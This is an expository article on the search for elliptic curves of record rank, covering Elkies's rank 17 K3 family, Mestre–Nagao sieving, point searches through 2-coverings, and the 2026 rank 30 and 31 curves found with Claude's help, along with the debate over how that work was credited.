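The problem had too many unknown coefficients to solve for directly. The method in the 2007 lectures starts at a point of the parameter curve whose surface is already known, then uses a version of Newton's method to move to nearby points, meaning points whose difference from the first is divisible by a high power of some prime. From enough nearby surfaces, one can guess equations for the whole collection, check them exactly, and then substitute the exceptional point. Elkies could also work with an easier slicing of the same surface and convert the result into the slicing with rank 17.

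The equation appears in *An elliptic K3 surface X/Q(t) with Mordell-Weil rank 17, I*, dated 25 August 2026:

y² = x³ − 27S(t)x + (27/4)T(t).

S and T are polynomials with whole-number coefficients. Their degrees, 8 and 12, are the largest possible for a K3 surface. The leading coefficient of S has 24 digits and that of T has 37. Elkies lists 17 points Pᵢ = (xᵢ(t), yᵢ(t)), where xᵢ and yᵢ are polynomials of degrees 4 and 6. Each point traces a curve on the surface, called a section, that meets every fibre once.

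To prove the 17 points independent, Elkies computes the determinant of their height pairings, as one would for points on a single curve. For points that depend on t, height measures the degree of the coordinates instead of their number of digits. All 17 points have height 4. The pairing of two different points is 2 minus the number of values of t at which they coincide, counted with multiplicity and including complex values and t = ∞. The entries of the 17 × 17 matrix are therefore whole numbers, and the determinant can be computed without rounding. It is 948, which is not zero, so the points are independent. Rank 18 is impossible, so the rank is exactly 17. The determinant also equals that of the Néron–Severi group, so the 17 points generate all the others.

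Four fibres that Elkies found within eleven days in spring 2006 had higher rank than any curve known before:

| Rank at least | Value of t | Found |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | −2/377 | 21 April 2006 |
| 26 | −308/251 | 25 April 2006 |
| 27 | 2456/135 | 1 May 2006 |
| 28 | −9529/5471 | 1 May 2006 |

Elkies announced the rank 28 curve on 3 May and held back the other three. The rank 27 curve first appeared in a 2016 paper by Klagsbrun, Sherman and Weigandt. Elkies supplied the curves of ranks 25 and 26 only in January 2021, after Andrew Sutherland asked about gaps in the list of known ranks.

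The rank 28 curve has 11 independent points beyond the 17 it inherits from its family. Martin and McMillen had gained 13 over their family, so the new record came from starting with a family of much higher rank. The family also gives curves with very large coefficients at values of t that have few digits. For the rank 28 curve, the numerator and denominator of t have only four digits each, while the two long coefficients in the minimal equation have 56 and 83.

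No other source of such curves was known for a long time. As far as Elkies knows, every curve of rank above 24 found before summer 2026, including the rank 29 curve of 2024, came from a high-rank slicing of this K3 surface.

### Rank 18, and infinitely many curves of rank 19

One can raise the rank of a family by keeping only those t for which an extra point becomes rational. In the family y² = x³ − x + t², a point with x = 2 must satisfy y² = t² + 6. It is rational only when t² + 6 is a square. Setting

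t = (u² − 6)/(2u)

makes t² + 6 the square of (u² + 6)/(2u) for every nonzero u. The result is a new family with parameter u and a third point, R = (2, (u² + 6)/(2u)).

R is independent of the two old points. Replacing u by −6/u does not change t, so the curve and the old points stay the same, but R becomes −R. If mR plus some combination of the old points were O, then −mR plus the same combination would also be O, and subtracting would give 2mR = O. R is not a torsion point, so m must be zero. The old points are independent of each other, so their coefficients must be zero too. The new family therefore has rank at least 3. Writing t in terms of u in this way is called a quadratic base change, because each t comes from two values of u.

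Elkies applies it to the rank 17 family. The extra points come from curves on the K3 surface that meet each fibre twice, and their coordinates involve the square root of a quadratic polynomial in t. One of the simplest conditions is that

4225t² + 38636t + 289444

be a square. Since 4225 is 65², one can write the square root as 65t + s and solve for t:

t = (289444 − s²)/(130s − 38636).

Substituting this into the equation gives a family in s of rank at least 18. Elkies counts 39,120 base changes of the rank 17 family that add an independent point in this way.

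A nineteenth point requires two such conditions at once. Elkies combines the first with the condition that 54756t² − 3269604t + 22473889 also be a square. The values of t that satisfy both correspond to rational points on another elliptic curve,

E₀: y² = x³ + 1029367969x² − 42900734074705920x.

E₀ has rank 4, so it has infinitely many rational points. These points give infinitely many values of t, and by Silverman's theorem infinitely many of the resulting curves have rank at least 19. Rank 28, by contrast, was reached in a single successful search.

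It does not give a family of rank 19 over Q(t), because no formula in one free parameter gives the points of E₀. Such a formula can satisfy two quadratic conditions only if the quadratics share a root, counting a missing t² term as a root at infinity. Néron's two quadratics shared a root at infinity, so one family over Q(t) could include both extra points. The 2007 lectures mention millions of usable pairs for the rank 17 surface, none of which gives such a family.

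The prospects are better on some other surfaces. In *Joint quadratic base changes of elliptic surfaces*, Dujella and Peral (2026) study another of Elkies's K3 surfaces, whose family has rank 4 and a torsion point of order 4 (four copies of it add up to O). They list 194 conditions, of which 50 are quadratics that factor over the rational numbers. Two quadratics with rational coefficients can share exactly one root only if both factor in this way. The record rank over Q(t) for families with this torsion group is now 6, two more than the rank of the original family.

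That figure comes from Dujella's *Infinite families of elliptic curves with high rank and prescribed torsion*. For curves with no torsion point other than O, it still lists records of 18 over Q(t) and 19 for infinitely many curves, both credited to Elkies (2006) and C. R. Hill (2026). Going by the titles of Hill's preprints, one presents two families of rank at least 18 and another gets 19 independent points from two quadratic base changes of a K3 surface. Hill has therefore matched Elkies's records with new constructions, but nobody has raised either record in twenty years, while the record for a single curve rose from 28 to 32.

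### Rubinstein's reconstruction of the equation

Elkies described the method in 2007 but left out the equation, whose coefficients have about 800 digits in total. The x-coordinates of the 17 points have another 1,200 or more. Elkies expected that others could reconstruct the equation from the 2007 notes as a difficult exercise. The published rank 28 curve would probably not help them find the equation, but they could use it to check their result. Isomorphic curves have the same j-invariant, a number computed from A and B. Setting the family's j-invariant equal to the rank 28 curve's gives a polynomial equation for t. If the reconstruction is correct, this equation has a rational solution for which the family gives a curve isomorphic to the rank 28 curve.

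To Elkies's surprise, nobody solved the puzzle for almost twenty years. In August 2026, Michael Rubinstein emailed Elkies an equation that he reported finding with the language models Claude and Grok. Rubinstein had also located the curves of rank 27 and 28 among its fibres. The email arrived one day before #273 appeared on the leaderboard.

Elkies published the family within a week. Most of the work dates from 2006, but he chose the 17 points anew to make them shorter to write down. He printed the long polynomials in a format that readers can paste into a computer algebra system or an AI session, so anyone can now search the fibres. He checked before publishing that neither #273 nor #302 is among them. A follow-up paper is to explain how he computed the surface.

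## Picking promising curves and finding extra points on them

Only a few of the curves in Elkies's family of rank 17 have many points beyond the ones they inherit from the family, and computing the rank of millions of curves to find those few is not feasible. Searchers therefore give each curve a score that is quick to compute and tends to be large when the rank is large. They then look for new points only on the curves with the highest scores.

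### Counting points modulo primes

The score depends on N_p, the number of points on the curve modulo a prime p, counting O. For about half of the remainders x, x³ + Ax + B is a nonzero square modulo p. A nonzero square gives two values of y and a non-square gives none, so N_p is usually close to p + 1. Helmut Hasse proved that the difference, a_p = p + 1 − N_p, lies between −2√p and 2√p.

Curves with many rational points tend to have N_p above p + 1. The curve y² + y = x³ − 7x + 6, which has rank 3, illustrates one reason. It has two points with whole-number coordinates at each whole number x from −3 to 4 and at x = 8, 11 and 14. Modulo 29 these become 22 different points, and N₂₉ is 36, compared with p + 1 = 30. This doesn't prove that a higher rank means more points modulo p, because even the infinitely many multiples of a single point reduce to at most N_p points. Bryan Birch and Peter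 Swinnerton-Dyer turned the pattern into a conjecture in the 1960s, after computer experiments.

The modern form of the conjecture uses the L-function of the curve, which combines the counts for all primes:

L(E, s) = ∏ (1 − a_p p^(−s) + p^(1−2s))^(−1).

The primes of bad reduction have simpler factors, which do not matter here. At s = 1, the central point, the factor for p is p/N_p. If most N_p are unusually large, the product shrinks towards zero as more primes are included. Under the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture (BSD), the rank equals the analytic rank, which is the L-function's order of vanishing at s = 1.

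The score is minus the logarithm of this product, cut off at a bound B and without the bad primes:

S(B) = Σ ln(N_p/p), over primes p < B of good reduction.

Elkies and Klagsbrun trace the method to Mestre, who used it to find the first curve of rank 12 (*New rank records for elliptic curves having rational torsion*, 2020). Koh-ichi Nagao was apparently the first to apply it to the curves of a family. He used two other sums, Σ (2 − a_p) ln p / N_p and (1/B) Σ −a_p ln p. The name "Mestre–Nagao sum" now covers all such sums (*Murmurations of Mestre-Nagao sums*, 2024).

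Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer's original version of the conjecture predicts how fast the score S(B) grows. On a curve of rank r, the product of N_p/p over the primes below B should grow like a constant times (ln B)^r, so S(B) should be about r ln ln B plus a constant. This growth is so slow that raising B from 2¹³ (8,192) to 2¹⁸ (262,144) should add only 0.33 to the score for each unit of rank.

### Three curves scored by hand

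Modulo 7, the equation y² + y = x³ − 7x + 6 becomes y² + y = x³ − 1. As y runs through 0, 1, …, 6, the left-hand side takes the values 0, 2, 6, 5, 6, 2 and 0. At x = 0 the right-hand side is 6, which appears twice in that list, so there are 2 points. At x = 1, 2 and 4 it is 0, which also appears twice, so there are 6 more. At x = 3, 5 and 6 it is 5, which appears once, so there are 3 more. That makes 11 points, and the point at infinity, O, brings the total to 12. The prime 7 therefore contributes ln(12/7), or about 0.54, to the score.

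The same count for every prime below 30 gives the following values of N_p. A dash marks a prime of bad reduction.

| Prime | y² + y = x³ − x² (rank 0) | y² = x³ + 17 (rank 2) | y² + y = x³ − 7x + 6 (rank 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | – | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | – | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| 7 | 10 | 13 | 12 |
| 11 | – | 12 | 18 |
| 13 | 10 | 21 | 18 |
| 17 | 20 | – | 22 |
| 19 | 20 | 27 | 27 |
| 23 | 25 | 24 | 30 |
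| 29 | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| Score | 1.85 | 1.80 | 4.90 |

The curve of rank 3 has by far the highest score, but the curve of rank 0 scores slightly higher than the curve of rank 2. Of the rank 0 curve's score of 1.85, 1.43 comes from the primes 2 and 3, where the rank 2 curve has bad reduction and scores nothing. The rank 0 curve also has five torsion points, so N_p is a multiple of 5 at the primes in its column. At p = 2, N_p is therefore 5, the most that Hasse's theorem allows.

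The larger primes separate the curves better. From 11 to 29 the three scores rise by 0.07, 0.99 and 1.91, while the formula r ln ln B predicts 0, 1.10 and 1.64. Even among these primes, a single one can be misleading. The rank 0 curve has more points than the rank 2 curve at 23, and so few at 13 that its score drops by 0.26. Ten primes are therefore far too few to pick out a curve of rank 28 from many others of rank 20 or so. In practice, Elkies needed thousands.

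### Scoring millions of values of t

Counting points separately for every curve and every prime would take too long. But the count modulo p depends only on the remainder of t modulo p, so one table per prime is enough for the whole family. For the family y² = x³ − t²x + t² and p = 5, N₅ is 8 when t has remainder 1 or 4, and 9 when it has remainder 2 or 3. When t is divisible by 5, the curve has bad reduction. For p = 7, the counts are 12 for remainders 1 and 6, 10 for remainders 2 and 5, and 9 for remainders 3 and 4. These two tables give a score of 1.13 for t = 8 and 0.72 for t = 4, without any new counting. The value of t can also be a fraction. For example, 1/2 has remainder 3 modulo 5 because 2 · 3 has remainder 1.

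Elkies and Klagsbrun's program applies the tables to a block of fractions at once. It fixes a denominator b and sets up a row of counters, one for each numerator a in a long interval. The contributions of a prime p repeat every p places, so the program adds the same pattern of length p repeatedly along the row before moving to the next prime. After the last prime, each counter holds the score of one fraction a/b. The method resembles the sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds primes by crossing out every second number, every third number and so on.

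The program rounds each logarithm to a multiple of 1/1024 so every score fits in a 16-bit whole number, and the processor adds 16 of these at once. One processor thread scored 2²⁰ numerators (just over a million) in 3.2 seconds using all 6,542 primes below 2¹⁶, which required nearly seven billion additions. With only the primes below 2¹³, it took 0.19 seconds.

Only the curves that pass a first cut-off go on to a second round with more primes, and the cut-off rises from round to round. After the first round, the remaining curves are too scattered for the sieve to help, so the program looks up their counts one at a time. A low first cut-off lets through so many curves that these lookups take most of the time, while one that is too high permanently discards a record curve with unlucky counts at small primes. Elkies and Klagsbrun kept only about one t in a thousand after the first round. To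 reduce the risk of losing a good curve, they used primes up to a bound between 2¹³ and 2¹⁶ in that round, whereas earlier searches had mostly stopped below 1,000. They then doubled the bound in each round until it reached 2¹⁸.

Smaller searches work the same way. For three of its families, *On Parametric Spaces of Bicentric Quadrilaterals* (2016) keeps only curves whose sum is above 10 with primes up to 523 and then above 14 with primes up to 1979, before trying to compute the rank. *Partitions into Triples with Equal Products and Families of Elliptic Curves* (2024) uses a cut-off of 100 for Nagao's first sum with primes up to a million. Cut-offs for different sums and families are not comparable, and Elkies and Klagsbrun chose theirs by experiment.

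Elkies and Klagsbrun also had no good way to handle the primes of bad reduction. Known curves of high rank tend to have many small primes at which the reduced curve crosses itself with two tangent directions defined modulo p. The basic sum leaves these primes out, so for curve #302 it would include only 17 and 31 among the primes up to 41. Elkies and Klagsbrun gave each curve a fixed bonus for each such prime, which worked reasonably well but was, in their words, "clearly a hack".

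The score also becomes less reliable as t gets longer, because the conductor grows and the sum needs more primes to stabilize. Nobody has a formula for the probability that a curve with a given score has a given rank. A search that finds no record therefore doesn't prove that its region contains none, and Elkies and Klagsbrun could not estimate the probability that they had missed one.

### Finding long points through short slopes

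A high score doesn't give the coordinates of any points. The simplest 28 independent points Elkies could find on his 2006 curve have 28-digit integer x-coordinates. Trying every number of that length would take roughly 300 billion years at a billion values per second, so the search has to be for something shorter that determines the point.

One such quantity is the slope of a line through a point that is already known. If P₀ = (x₀, y₀) lies on y² = x³ + Ax + B, a line of slope m through P₀ meets the curve in two more points. Their x-coordinates add up to m² − x₀. By the quadratic formula, the difference u between them satisfies

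u² = m⁴ − 6x₀m² + 8y₀m − 3x₀² − 4A.

For rational m, the two points are rational exactly when the right-hand side is the square of a rational number. On y² = x³ + 17, the known point (−2, 3) gives u² = m⁴ + 12m² + 24m − 12. At m = 1 the right-hand side is 25, so the two x-coordinates add up to 3 and differ by 5, which gives the points (4, 9) and (−1, 4). The point (4, 9) is independent of (−2, 3), so this slope raises the lower bound on the rank from 1 to 2.

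The saving is clearer on y² = x³ − 2 with P = (3, 5), where the equation for the slopes is u² = m⁴ − 18m² + 40m − 27. One solution is m = 5383/1710, the slope of the line through P, 2P and −3P. Subtracting −3P from 2P gives 5P, whose x-coordinate has a 15-digit numerator and denominator. The slope's numerator and denominator have only four digits each, so a search through four-digit fractions can find 5P.

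The curve with coordinates m and u is an example of a 2-covering. Each rational point on it gives a rational point on the elliptic curve whose x-coordinate has about four times as many digits. Doubling a point lengthens its x-coordinate by the same factor, but 2-coverings also reach points that are not twice another rational point. Every rational point on the elliptic curve comes from one of a finite list of 2-coverings, and descent produces a list certain to include all of them. *Murmurations of Mestre-Nagao sums* notes that descent often ends in a plain search for points on such auxiliary curves.

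Elkies could not use descent on his candidates in 2006, because their coefficients were too large and they had no torsion point of order 2 to simplify the work. He used the 17 inherited points instead. They form a grid in 17 dimensions, in which a point's canonical height is the square of its distance from O. A new independent point adds another dimension, but its projection onto the original 17 may fall near the middle of a grid cell. In that case, adding inherited points moves the projection to the middle of other cells but never close to O, so every point reached this way has coordinates with many digits.

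Slopes avoid this problem. The length of the slope m depends on the point's distance from the midpoint between O and −P₀, so a point close to that midpoint has a short slope even if its own coordinates are long. Each P₀ in the grid gives a 2-covering, and two choices that differ by twice a grid point give equivalent coverings. This leaves 2¹⁷ − 1 = 131,071 inequivalent coverings, not counting the one for O. Elkies concentrated on the midpoints farthest from the grid. After a change of variable, the coverings' equations have much smaller coefficients than the elliptic curve's. He searched them with RATPOINTS, a program by Colin Stahlke and Michael Stoll that uses its own sieve to discard most fractions quickly.

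The number of short points does not reliably indicate the rank either. Elkies knew 1,174 pairs of whole-number points (x, ±y) on the rank 28 curve, but 2,810 on a curve of rank at least 25. On another curve in the family he found at least 2,564 pairs, all combinations of only 21 independent points.

### Six torsion records in 2020

Klagsbrun, who works at the Center for Communications Research in La Jolla, California, persuaded Elkies to return to record hunting in 2019. The paper describing their methods is about curves with torsion points, and it reports a new rank record for each cyclic torsion group of order 2 to 7. In a cyclic group, all the torsion points are multiples of a single one.

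| Order of torsion group | Old record | New record | Families searched | Curves found with the new rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | 20 | four K3 families of rank 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 14 | 15 | 13 K3 families of rank 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 12 | 13 | two K3 families of rank 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 8 | 9 | all curves with a point of order 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 8 | 9 | all curves with a point of order 6 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 6 | all curves with a point of order 7 | 1 |

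Elkies and Klagsbrun describe their search as vastly larger than any before it, but it raised no rank record by more than one. For order 3, they searched a region of 2⁴³ (nearly nine trillion) pairs of numerator and denominator in each of the 13 families. They found 34 curves that equalled the old record and one that beat it. For order 5, they searched positive fractions with numerators and denominators up to 2²⁹ (about 537 million) and found 392 curves of rank 8, three of them already known, and one of rank 9.

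At the published sieve speeds, sieving the 13 families for order 3 with primes below 2¹³ would take one processor thread about eight months. The region for order 5 contains 2⁵⁸ pairs, which would take about 1,650 years on one thread, or two months on 10,000 threads. These rough estimates assume that the program scores every pair, and they leave out the later rounds, the descents and the point searches. A first round with primes up to 2¹⁶ would take about 17 times as long.

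For order 5, Elkies and Klagsbrun reported a search only up to 2²⁸ in their March 2020 preprint, with 151 curves of rank 8 and no new record. They doubled the limit for the published version and found the record curve at t = 266165145/442317512, whose denominator lies between the old limit and the new one.

Their search for curves with a point of order 6 shows how much depends on the family. They began with a family of rank 3 due to Shoichi Kihara, which contains many curves of rank 8 at small values of t. They found no more once the numerator or denominator of t passed about 2¹³·⁵, or 11,600. Either such curves become rare very quickly or the score no longer detects them. They then moved to the simpler family of all curves with a point of order 6, which has smaller coefficients, and found their record there. Before the paper appeared in print, Maksym Voznyy found another curve of rank 9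 at a small value of t in a more complicated family of rank 2.

For most of the torsion groups, Elkies and Klagsbrun used descent to discard candidates and then searched the 2-coverings it produced. For torsion of order 3, a full descent with 2-coverings was infeasible, so they started with the coverings that came from the inherited points and added more whenever they found a new point. This worked better than they expected, probably because the curves had many short points that almost any method would have found.

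### The rank 29 curve of 2024

The rank 29 curve has no torsion point other than O. Diehl, in *New Rank 29 Elliptic Curve*, gives its equation:

y² + xy = x³ − 27006183241630922218434652145297453784768054621836357954737385x + 55258058551342376475736699591118191821521067032535079608372404779149413277716173425636721497

Elkies and Klagsbrun's curve of rank at least 29 comes from the K3 surface that Elkies had used in 2006, but from a different way of slicing it into elliptic curves. Quanta Magazine reports that there were hundreds of possible slicings, most of which looked unpromising. By accident, Elkies and Klagsbrun found a second slicing whose curves, with the usual exceptions, all inherit 17 points. They then used the sieve from their 2020 paper and searched each good candidate for points outside the inherited group. According to the Simons Collaboration's *Record breaking elliptic curve!*,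 this gave 12 more independent points on the new curve, one more than on the rank 28 curve.

### Why the step from 28 to 29 took 18 years

In Dujella's *History of elliptic curves rank records*, the record rises from 6 in 1974 to 28 in 2006, with no wait longer than six years. The earlier wait between rank 4 in 1945 and rank 6 in 1974 was longer than the one after 2006.

There is no sign of a large search for rank 29 during most of the 18 years. About 13 years passed before Klagsbrun offered Elkies fast code and computing power in 2019. Other people had little chance of finding a rank 29 curve first in the meantime, because Elkies had not published the equation of his family. The joint search of the original family produced no record, and they left the problem alone for another four years. They resumed in 2024 and found the rank 29 curve within months.

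The failed search shows that the pause was not the only reason. In 2006 Elkies had looked through millions of curves, and Klagsbrun's code could handle tens of trillions, according to Quanta Magazine. But the rank 28 curve comes from a fraction t whose numerator and denominator are below 10,000, and there are only about 120 million such fractions. To reach tens of trillions, a search must allow numerators and denominators of several million. Three extra digits in the numerator and denominator add about 24 digits to one coefficient of the curve and 36 to the other, because the coefficients have degrees 8 and 12 in t. Most of the extra curves therefore have much larger coefficients than the rank 28 curve. Their points are probably harder to find, and their scores are less reliable.

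The second slicing gave new small curves to search. The long coefficients of the rank 29 curve have 62 and 92 digits, compared with 56 and 83 for the rank 28 curve, so it is far smaller than most of the curves in the failed search. Fast code made it practical to search the new family thoroughly, but the same code had found nothing better than rank 28 in the old one. The change of family therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as the speed. The same two mathematicians found their curve of rank at least 30 about a year later, a much shorter gap than the one between the rank 28 and rank 29 curves.

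## How the rank 30 and 31 curves were found and what Claude contributed

Alpöge and Howell have released two equations and 61 points, which are enough to prove the ranks, but there appears to be no detailed account of how they and Claude found the curves. A record search involves choosing a family, scoring its curves and looking for extra points on the highest-scoring ones. Neither Alpöge and Howell nor Anthropic seems to have described any of these steps. The evidence is a few lines on the leaderboard, some sentences in the press, a check by Elkies and a remark in a video.

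### What the finders and the press disclosed

Each curve on the Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard has a commentary. Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, edited the one for #273 four and a half hours after the submission. At that time it covered the missing point and the curve's exact rank but did not mention Claude or a method. In a one-sentence commentary on #302, Howell names the finders and claims an exact rank of 31, assuming two unproved conjectures.

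Bischoff adds that the model was an internal variant of Claude that is not available to the public, and that Alpöge and Howell, who both know the field of elliptic curves well, got their result with "a relatively simple prompt". Bischoff does not include the prompt or give a source for this remark. The article is an English version of one that Spektrum published on 25 August, so the remark probably dates from the first two days after #302 appeared, when outsiders had had little time to study the curves.

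Very different prompts could count as simple. Epoch AI's own prompt for the problem defines the rank, asks for a curve with 30 independent points and explains the file format for the answer. It gives no advice on families or sieves, so an AI system given only this prompt would have to choose the whole strategy. Nothing indicates that Alpöge and Howell used it. They could instead have asked Claude, in a sentence or two, to search a particular slicing of a particular K3 surface. That prompt would already specify the family, and the choice of family seems to have mattered at least as much as fast code in the search for rank 29.

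Ordinary programs must have done most of the computing. Scoring a curve means counting points modulo thousands of primes, and one of the points on #302 has an x-coordinate with a 43-digit numerator. A language model would not do calculations of this size by writing out the arithmetic. Claude probably wrote programs, ran them and changed them in response to the results. It is unclear whether it wrote a new sieve or adapted existing software.

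There are no public figures for the computing time, the number of attempts or the length of the project. It is also unclear how much Alpöge and Howell contributed. They may have pointed Claude to the right papers and corrected its mistakes, or they may have done little more than pose the problem and check the answer. Howell's sentence and Bischoff's article are consistent with either.

### Elkies's check

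The best evidence on the family is Elkies's paper *An elliptic K3 surface X/Q(t) with Mordell-Weil rank 17, I*, dated two days after #302 appeared. He wrote that Alpöge and Howell had not revealed their method and that neither curve is in his rank 17 family.

The j-invariant can be used to check exactly whether #273 belongs to Elkies's family. In the family, the j-invariant is a fraction whose numerator is a constant times S(t)³. Since S has degree 8, setting the fraction equal to the j-invariant of #273 gives a polynomial equation for t of degree at most 24. A computer can find every rational solution of such an equation, however many digits the solution has. If there is none, #273 is not a fibre of the family. Elkies does not explain how he checked the two curves, but he recommends j-invariants for locating the rank 28 curve in the family.

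The result also excludes the families of rank 18 that Elkies made by quadratic base change, because every curve in them is a fibre of the original family at a rational t. The same argument excludes his infinite set of curves of rank at least 19.

But the check does not rule out other slicings of the same K3 surface, such as the one that gave the rank 29 curve. Elkies wrote only that the new curves are not in "our fibration", the slicing from 2006.

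### The report of reverse engineering

On 15 October 2026, the Mathstodon account theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted a video by Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a number theorist at the University of Connecticut. Lozano-Robledo called it "unfortunate that someone else had to come in and reverse engineer the examples". According to him, the reverse engineering revealed that the curves were found by exploiting human work, such as Elkies's own work and his work with Klagsbrun.

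In the quotation, Lozano-Robledo does not say who did the reverse engineering or which work the search exploited, and no written version of the analysis seems to be public. He knows the subject well, so the claim deserves some weight, but he is reporting someone else's argument, which others cannot yet examine. When Costa and Lozano-Robledo introduce #302 in their own paper, they credit Claude's help without discussing the family.

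There are at least two ways to trace a curve to its family. One, used in Elkies's check, is to find the value of t from the curve's j-invariant and the family's equation. Anyone could then confirm the result from the equation and that value.

If the equation is not available, it may still be possible to identify the family from the points. For two inherited points on a fibre, the height pairing is roughly their pairing in the family multiplied by a number that depends on t, and the approximation improves as t gets longer. In Elkies's family, the pairings of the 17 listed points are whole numbers between −2 and 4, and 1,311 pairs of points ±P have the smallest possible height, 4. A fibre of such a family should therefore have many points of similar height whose pairings cluster around multiples of one number. Someone could use this pattern to recover the family's whole-number pairing matrix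 and its determinant. Every rank 17 slicing of Elkies's surface has determinant 948, because such a slicing has no broken fibres and its determinant must equal that of the surface's Néron–Severi group. Finding 948 on #273 would therefore be evidence that the curve comes from this surface, even without an equation for the slicing. It is unknown whether anyone has done this.

A match would be strong evidence that the finders used that family, since a randomly chosen curve has almost no chance of belonging to a given family of rank 17. It would not show what the prompt was, how much computing time was used or who suggested the family.

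### A conjectural reconstruction

The ranks suggest that the search started from a family of rank 17 or more. The record curves of 2000, 2006 and 2024 each have 11 to 13 more independent points than their families guarantee. From a family of rank 17, #273 would need 13 extra points and #302 would need 14, compared with 19 and 20 from Mestre's family of rank 11. For a long time, the only known families of rank 17 or more came from Elkies's surface. But C. R. Hill published other families of rank 18 in 2026, and Claude may have found a new one, so the ranks do not establish that the search used Elkies's surface.

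Claude may have searched another slicing of Elkies's surface, perhaps the one that gave the rank 29 curve. This is the simplest explanation that fits both Elkies's check and Lozano-Robledo's remark. If this conjecture is right, the work would have gone roughly as follows.

Claude would first have needed an equation for the surface. Elkies had not yet published one, but Rubinstein had just reconstructed the equation with Claude and Grok, so the task was within reach of AI systems that month. Elkies calls the timing a coincidence, and nothing suggests the two projects were connected.

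The next step would be to choose a slicing. One can calculate a slicing's rank in the surface's Néron–Severi group before working out the slicing's equation. The published rank 29 curve would have provided a test for the second slicing, as the rank 28 curve did for the first.

Elkies and Klagsbrun had described a fast sieve for this kind of search in 2020, and Elkies's 2007 lectures explain how to use the inherited points to find new ones through 2-coverings. Claude could have implemented both methods from these descriptions. Computing a regulator would then have confirmed that the points were independent.

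"Exploiting" the work of Elkies and Klagsbrun could also mean using their sieve on a family from a different surface. They published the sieve in 2020 and found the second slicing in 2024, so mentioning them together doesn't show which work was meant. #273 and #302 may also have come from different families.

### Epoch AI's hope for a new idea

When Epoch AI listed the problem, it wrote that constructing curves of high rank seemed difficult, and it hoped that an AI solution would come from "a useful new idea". The solution that Epoch asks for cannot show whether this happened, because the checking program tests only whether the submitted points are rational and independent. It would also accept a curve found by a well-known method with more computing time.

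There is no public evidence of a new idea behind #273 or #302. Elkies and Klagsbrun had found their own curve of rank at least 30 eleven months earlier, so reaching that rank did not require a new idea from an AI. If the reconstruction above is correct, the family and the main search techniques were also Elkies and Klagsbrun's. Reconstructing Elkies's surface would still have been a considerable achievement, because nobody had managed it in almost twenty years, but the surface would not have been new. There could still be a new idea in a detail that the finders have not disclosed, such as a better score or a faster way to find points.

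Epoch's page now labels the problem "Solved (human + AI)" and names an internal Claude model as the first to solve it. Epoch gives the AI more weight in the text below the label, where it writes that the solution is credited to Claude, with Alpöge and Howell, "so we are marking the problem as solved by AI". Epoch relied on the finders' own credit line, so its label is not a separate assessment of how they divided the work. "Human + AI" is the safer description because two specialists took part and the extent of their help is unknown.

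### Who gets the credit

Accounts of the two curves differ in how they credit Claude:

| Source | Finders | Role of Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard | Claude, Alpöge, Howell | first of three finders |
| MathWorld | Claude, Alpöge, Howell | the same, citing the leaderboard |
| Epoch AI | Claude, with Alpöge and Howell | main solver |
| Elkies | Alpöge and Howell | "also used" by them |
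| Costa and Lozano-Robledo | Alpöge and Howell | helped them |
| *Rank ≥ 31* | Alpöge and Howell | no mention |

The first line is the strongest evidence, because Howell wrote it and knows what each of the three did. By listing Claude first, Howell and Alpöge also took less credit for themselves. But Alpöge's employer sells Claude and benefits from such results. The other lines in the table seem to reflect different conventions for crediting software more than different information about the search.

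Mathematicians had been debating these conventions since the Leiden Declaration appeared in June 2026. Thousands have signed it, according to *Transformation*, Konstantin Kakaes's weekly column in Quanta Magazine. The declaration calls on mathematicians to disclose their use of AI but reserves credit and responsibility for people. The commentary on #302 discloses the use of AI but does not reserve credit for people. Dujella's *Rank ≥ 31* credits only people, without disclosing that AI was used. Costa and Lozano-Robledo meet both demands by writing that Alpöge and Howell found the curve with the help of Claude.

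Kakaes reports that Anthropic lists Claude as the author of papers. OpenAI signs its results with the company's name, while Google DeepMind still names its researchers. In November, when announcing the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge again described Claude as a collaborator, writing, "Claude and I have had a great time together".

David Holmes, who helped write the declaration, told Kakaes that an author traditionally has the idea, writes the text, takes responsibility for mistakes and can answer questions about the work. For a record curve, the text and responsibility for mistakes hardly matter, because there is little to write and a computer can detect a mistake in the equation or the points. The idea and the ability to explain it matter more, and the public record of #273 and #302 lacks both.

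Lozano-Robledo's complaint is about this gap, and he does not object to AI in general. He and Costa declare in their paper that they used Claude Opus 5.5 to review the literature, write code, look for examples and referee their first draft. The acknowledgements thank Elkies, Jain, Klagsbrun and Li for making their curves public but do not mention Alpöge and Howell, although the paper also uses #302. In the video, Lozano-Robledo regrets that it took a third party to tell mathematicians whose work the search had used. The Leiden Declaration similarly warns that AI "may obscure, but does not replace, the collective human labor behind a result".

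There appears to be no public reply from Alpöge, Howell or Anthropic. One possible defence is that record hunters have often kept their methods secret. Quanta Magazine reports that when Klagsbrun proposed the joint search to Elkies, part of his request was "Show me your secrets!" Elkies kept the equation of the rank 17 family private for twenty years, and he and Klagsbrun did not announce their rank 30 curve until someone else had published one. The leaderboard does not require a method either. Still, Elkies explained the origin of the rank 28 curve in lectures a year after finding it, and a researcher can acknowledge a source without revealing an equation or a value of t.

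Using someone's mathematics does not make that person a co-author. The mathematician Tim Gowers made this point about an OpenAI model that disproved the unit distance conjecture in geometry. He observed that the model had relied on difficult mathematics by humans, but thought it right that nobody had credited the solution to a human. The complaint about the curves is only that an acknowledgement was missing. If the search used Elkies's surface or his and Klagsbrun's sieve, one sentence in the commentary would have been enough, and omitting it was a real fault. But until someone publishes the reverse engineering, outsiders cannot tell how much the finders relied on that work.

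### Eighteen years against three days

Press coverage contrasted Claude's speed with that of people. Spektrum wrote that humans had needed 18 years for the previous advance, and the subheading of Bischoff's article was that Claude "beat the record in days". The 18 years are the time between the announcements of ranks 28 and 29, and the "days" are the three and a half between the submissions of #273 and #302. Neither figure measures how long anyone worked on a search, and nobody was searching on a large scale for most of the 18 years.

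Records can also come quickly without AI once someone has a good family of curves. Elkies found his curves of rank at least 27 and 28 on the same day in 2006. The short gap between #273 and #302 may have a similar explanation. Alpöge and Howell may also have had both curves, or good candidates for both, before submitting the first.

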